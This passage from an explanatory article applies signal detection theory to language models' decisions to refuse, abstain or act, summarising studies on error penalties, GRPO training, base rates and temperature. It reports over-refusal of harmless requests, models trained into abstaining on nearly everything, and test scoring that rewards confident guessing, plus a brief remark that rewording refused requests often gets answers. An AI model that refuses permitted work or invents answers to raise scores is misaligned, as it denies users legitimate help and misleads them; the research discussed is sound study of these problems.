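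Mice evolved among predators that could kill them, so a mouse may treat a puff of air as a sign of something much worse. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalty for being caught by 200 when the agents learned from stored experience. By the same calculation, an agent should then enter only if its chance of being caught is below 0.5%. The agents took more varied routes and followed the walls more, but they still didn't wait at the entrance. When Han and colleagues also penalised actions whose value was uncertain, the overlap between the places that agents and mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%.

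These changes made the agents behave more like mice, but did not necessarily make them better at the original task. A puff of air does a mouse no lasting harm, so the mice may have been too quick to avoid the robot. To find out whether the original agents took too many risks, researchers would have to calculate the best policy for a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, and compare the agents' behavior with it.

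## Sensitivity and criterion in language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant with further training (post-training). An assistant often has to make decisions on unclear evidence, such as whether a request is harmful, whether its answer is likely to be right, or whether to use a tool such as a search engine. Each decision has the same four possible outcomes as the deer's.

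| Decision | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request? | Refuses a harmful request | Answers a harmful request | Refuses a harmless request | Answers a harmless request |
| Abstain from answering? | Abstains when its answer would have been wrong | Gives a wrong answer | Abstains when its answer would have been right | Gives a right answer |
| Act? | Acts when action is warranted | Fails to act when action is warranted | Acts when action is not warranted | Does nothing when action is not warranted |

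### Refusing harmful requests

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones with a d′ of 3. If answering a harmful request does 999 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one, the best threshold is midway between the means of the two distributions. Out of a million requests, the model then refuses 933 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 67,000 harmless ones, so nearly 99% of its refusals are false alarms. If answering a harmful request does only ten times as much damage, the best threshold is 1.5 standard deviations higher, and the model refuses about 490 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones. A model should therefore refuse on much weaker evidence when a request could help someone build a weapon than when it could help someone write an insult.

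If developers measure only how often a model refuses harmless requests, they can't tell whether it discriminates poorly or refuses too readily.

After a refusal, a user can reword the request and try again. If each of ten versions had an independent 7% chance of getting an answer, at least one would get an answer about half the time.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a model has a probability q of answering a question correctly. It scores 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

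q − λ(1 − q)

which is above zero when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). To make a chosen confidence t the right point to answer, set λ/(1 + λ) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

λ = t/(1 − t)

This is the optimal rule from the deer's case, with L equal to 1 and G equal to λ. The penalty is 1 point for a t of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating such a penalty in the question itself. (They give the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make 67% the right point to answer.)

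With no penalty, t is zero, and answering beats abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 30% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. Guessing on those 40 gives it an average score of 72, compared with 60 if it abstains. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, guessing would lower its average score to −12, while abstaining would still give it 60.

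Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests of language models mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They argue this helps explain why models keep inventing facts, since developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on these tests.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on a test of factual questions, despite making far more errors. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would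 have rejected the method. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes.

### Telling a model the threshold

Stating the penalty helps only if the model adjusts to it. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained would have.

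Moon tested 12 versions of smaller open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A model should never abstain less when the stated confidence threshold rises, but raising it from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points. On an average of 13.5% of the questions, a model's responses were inconsistent with having a fixed confidence in its answer. For example, a model might abstain at one threshold but answer at a higher one.

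Wording had a much larger effect. Moon added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Abstention had little room to rise in these models, but it also changed by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions. Someone who saw only the 91% figure could easily conclude that the models had adopted a strict threshold.

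Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. He measured the probability the model assigned to its own answer being correct, adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method clearly beat the abstention line at 50%, but at 75% the difference could have been chance. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method could score worse than always abstaining. The models' answers therefore carry usable evidence about whether they are right, but the adjustment doesn't reliably transfer to new questions.

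### Training with error penalties

Developers can also include the penalty in the reward for reinforcement learning. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains a separate model for each penalty, so each model learns only one threshold. Training one model to follow any threshold stated in the question has proved harder. Wu and colleagues made an early attempt using the t/(1 − t) penalty, but their model gave about as many wrong answers whatever threshold it was given.

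*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to GRPO, a common training method. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO reinforces the answers that earn more than the group's average. GRPO also divides each answer's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which usually removes the effect of the penalty's size.

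Suppose a model gives six wrong answers to a question and abstains twice. When t is 50%, each wrong answer loses 1 point. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each abstention a weight of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73. When t is 90%, each wrong answer loses 9 points, but the average and standard deviation are also nine times as large, so the weight is still 1.73. The size of the penalty affects the weights only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

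He and colleagues removed the division. To stop the largest penalties from dominating, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, which doesn't change how confident the model must be for answering to be better than abstaining. When the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

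The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its criterion at 90% was far from optimal. With an accuracy of 81% and a penalty of 9, it lost an average of 0.9 points on each question it answered, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining. Even an accuracy of 90% wouldn't show that its criterion was optimal, because the optimal rule applies to each question separately, and a model could average 90% by answering some questions with near certainty and others with a 60% chance of being right.

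Training can also make a model abstain too much. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school maths problems, with one reward for a right answer and another for "I don't know". Before this training, 70% of the model's answers were right. An optimal model would compare the two rewards for each problem and keep answering the problems it could usually solve.

The outcome of training instead depended mainly on whether an average attempt earned more reward than abstaining. If it did, the model kept answering. When abstaining earned sufficiently more, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of new problems. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a penalty of about 2.3 for wrong answers makes the two options equal, so a penalty of 3, which suits a threshold of 75%, could push it towards abstaining on almost everything. Like the foxes that stop digging,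 a model that has stopped answering gets no more rewards that could change its policy.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to state a confidence with each answer, which avoids choosing a threshold during training. The reward includes a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 50% or 90% gives 0.25. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. Users can then apply their own thresholds, an arrangement Jeffrey recommended for scientists.

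### Deciding whether to act

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 44 open models recommend an action. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, then asks whether using the tool would be wise. For example, using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room but not in a dangerously wet one. Dong and colleagues scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it would bring the situation to normal. The right answer is yes for any score above zero.

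A curve was fitted to the share of yes answers at each score. Its steepness measures sensitivity, and the criterion is the score at which the curve reaches 50%. An ideal criterion would be close to zero.

Sensitivity usually rose with model size within a family. In Qwen3, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion was much less closely related to size. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so one recommended actions too rarely and the other too often.

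Dong and colleagues could determine the criterion well for 21 models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. Eighteen of the 21 answered yes less often than they should have. This is an error on these questions, because each has a right answer that doesn't depend on the consequences of a mistake. The same bias toward no could be sensible in an assistant whose needless actions did more damage than its missed opportunities.

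A model's criterion on these questions also does little to predict its readiness to act elsewhere. Across models, its correlation with the criterion on a benchmark of when to call a software tool was −0.01. Sensitivity generalized better, predicting d′ on three of four other benchmarks.

The best evidence that sensitivity and criterion are separate comes from shifting the criterion. Dong and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activity that made them more likely to say yes, then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves with that pattern added. All four became more likely to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. The change carried over to six other benchmarks. Accuracy generally rose where a model had acted too rarely and fell where it had already acted too often, as signal detection theory predicts. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity but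 also moved the criterion close to zero.

### Sign, size and the word "No"

The deer responds more often as the evidence for a wolf gets stronger, but Dong and colleagues' models responded mostly to whether an action would help and hardly at all to how much it would help. Their share of yes answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1.

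Ignoring the size of the benefit does no harm on this test, because any positive score makes "yes" the right answer, but it would matter if the model had to weigh an action's benefits against its drawbacks. Some of the flatness may also come from the scores, because the questions describe the size of a problem only with words such as "slightly" and "dangerously", and when a different model rated the strength of the tools, it gave exactly the same rating only two-thirds of the time.

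The criterion is also less exact than it looks from a figure such as +2.18. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of yes answers never reached 50% at any score, so their criterion is the point where the fitted curve would reach 50%. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign and the ranking of the criteria.

A model can seem reluctant to act because it prefers the word "No". To test for this, Dong and colleagues asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that is reluctant to act should say "Yes" more often to these questions, while one that prefers "No" will tend to say "No" again and so seem more willing to act. In three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the preference for "No" explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance. The other 12 models were still reluctant even with this preference accounted for.

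### Stated base rates

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or by AI. In a pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the label "AI" to at most 14% of the chat messages it had written itself. Yet its confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. The model could tell the messages apart to some extent but was strongly biased against answering "AI".

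The main study compared six base models, which had learned only to predict text, with their post-trained versions. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so by Bayes' rule the odds that any particular text came from AI should become 16 times as high. The ideal shift in log odds is ln 16, or 2.77.

The base models shifted their criteria by only 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. People also usually shift too little. Five of the six post-trained models shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by 1.21, about the same as its base version.

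These figures depend on the prompt's wording, even when the information is the same. The post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 (multiplying the odds by about 42,000) when the prompt gave the share of AI texts first, but by 5.61 (multiplying the odds by about 270) when it gave the share of human texts first.

Post-trained models also give more extreme log odds in general, which accounts for part of the overshoot. Laubrock compared each shift with how much a model's log odds varied between texts of the same kind. On that scale, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained ones. Most post-trained models gave the base rate more weight than the base models did, but the difference is smaller than it appears in the raw log odds.

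Under signal detection theory, changing the stated base rate should move the criterion but not sensitivity (d′). The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever base rate it was told. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction, so the theory fits these results approximately.

Signal detection theory has more difficulty explaining models whose sensitivity was below zero. The post-trained version of Qwen3 8B judged newspaper texts with a d′ of −1.01, so it tended to treat human articles as more AI-like than AI articles. A change of criterion cannot make d′ negative. Laubrock could separate the two kinds of text well using the model's internal activity, so the model had useful evidence but used it in the wrong direction when it answered. Developers have to change how such a model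 uses its evidence to improve it.

### Sampling temperature

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The temperature setting controls how strongly the model favours the most probable words, and lowering it makes the output more predictable. Temperature doesn't alter the network, so it might seem to change only the criterion.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested how temperature affects sensitivity and criterion in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 168,000 answers to factual questions at seven temperatures. The evidence was the average log probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, and sensitivity was how well this average separated right answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15, so temperature changed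 sensitivity as well as the criterion.

Higher temperatures did not make the models more accurate. The base version of Llama 3 answered 59% of one set of questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 34% at the highest. Temperature changes the answers themselves, so Cacioli had to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in a different set at each setting.

The measured criterion also rose with temperature, which means the models became less ready to respond, whereas Cacioli describes high temperatures as making a model readier to respond. The models never chose between answering and abstaining in this study, so the criterion describes where their log probabilities fell on Cacioli's scale and may not predict when they would abstain.

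The marking adds further uncertainty. A check by hand found that the automatic marking had rejected about 30% of the correct answers. Cacioli assumes that this affected all temperatures equally, but the answers changed with the temperature.

Cacioli also tried to move the criterion with instructions. A prompt asking for conservative answers made the two post-trained models refuse 11% and 8% of the questions. The prompt barely moved the criterion but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, meaning the models' log probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were right.
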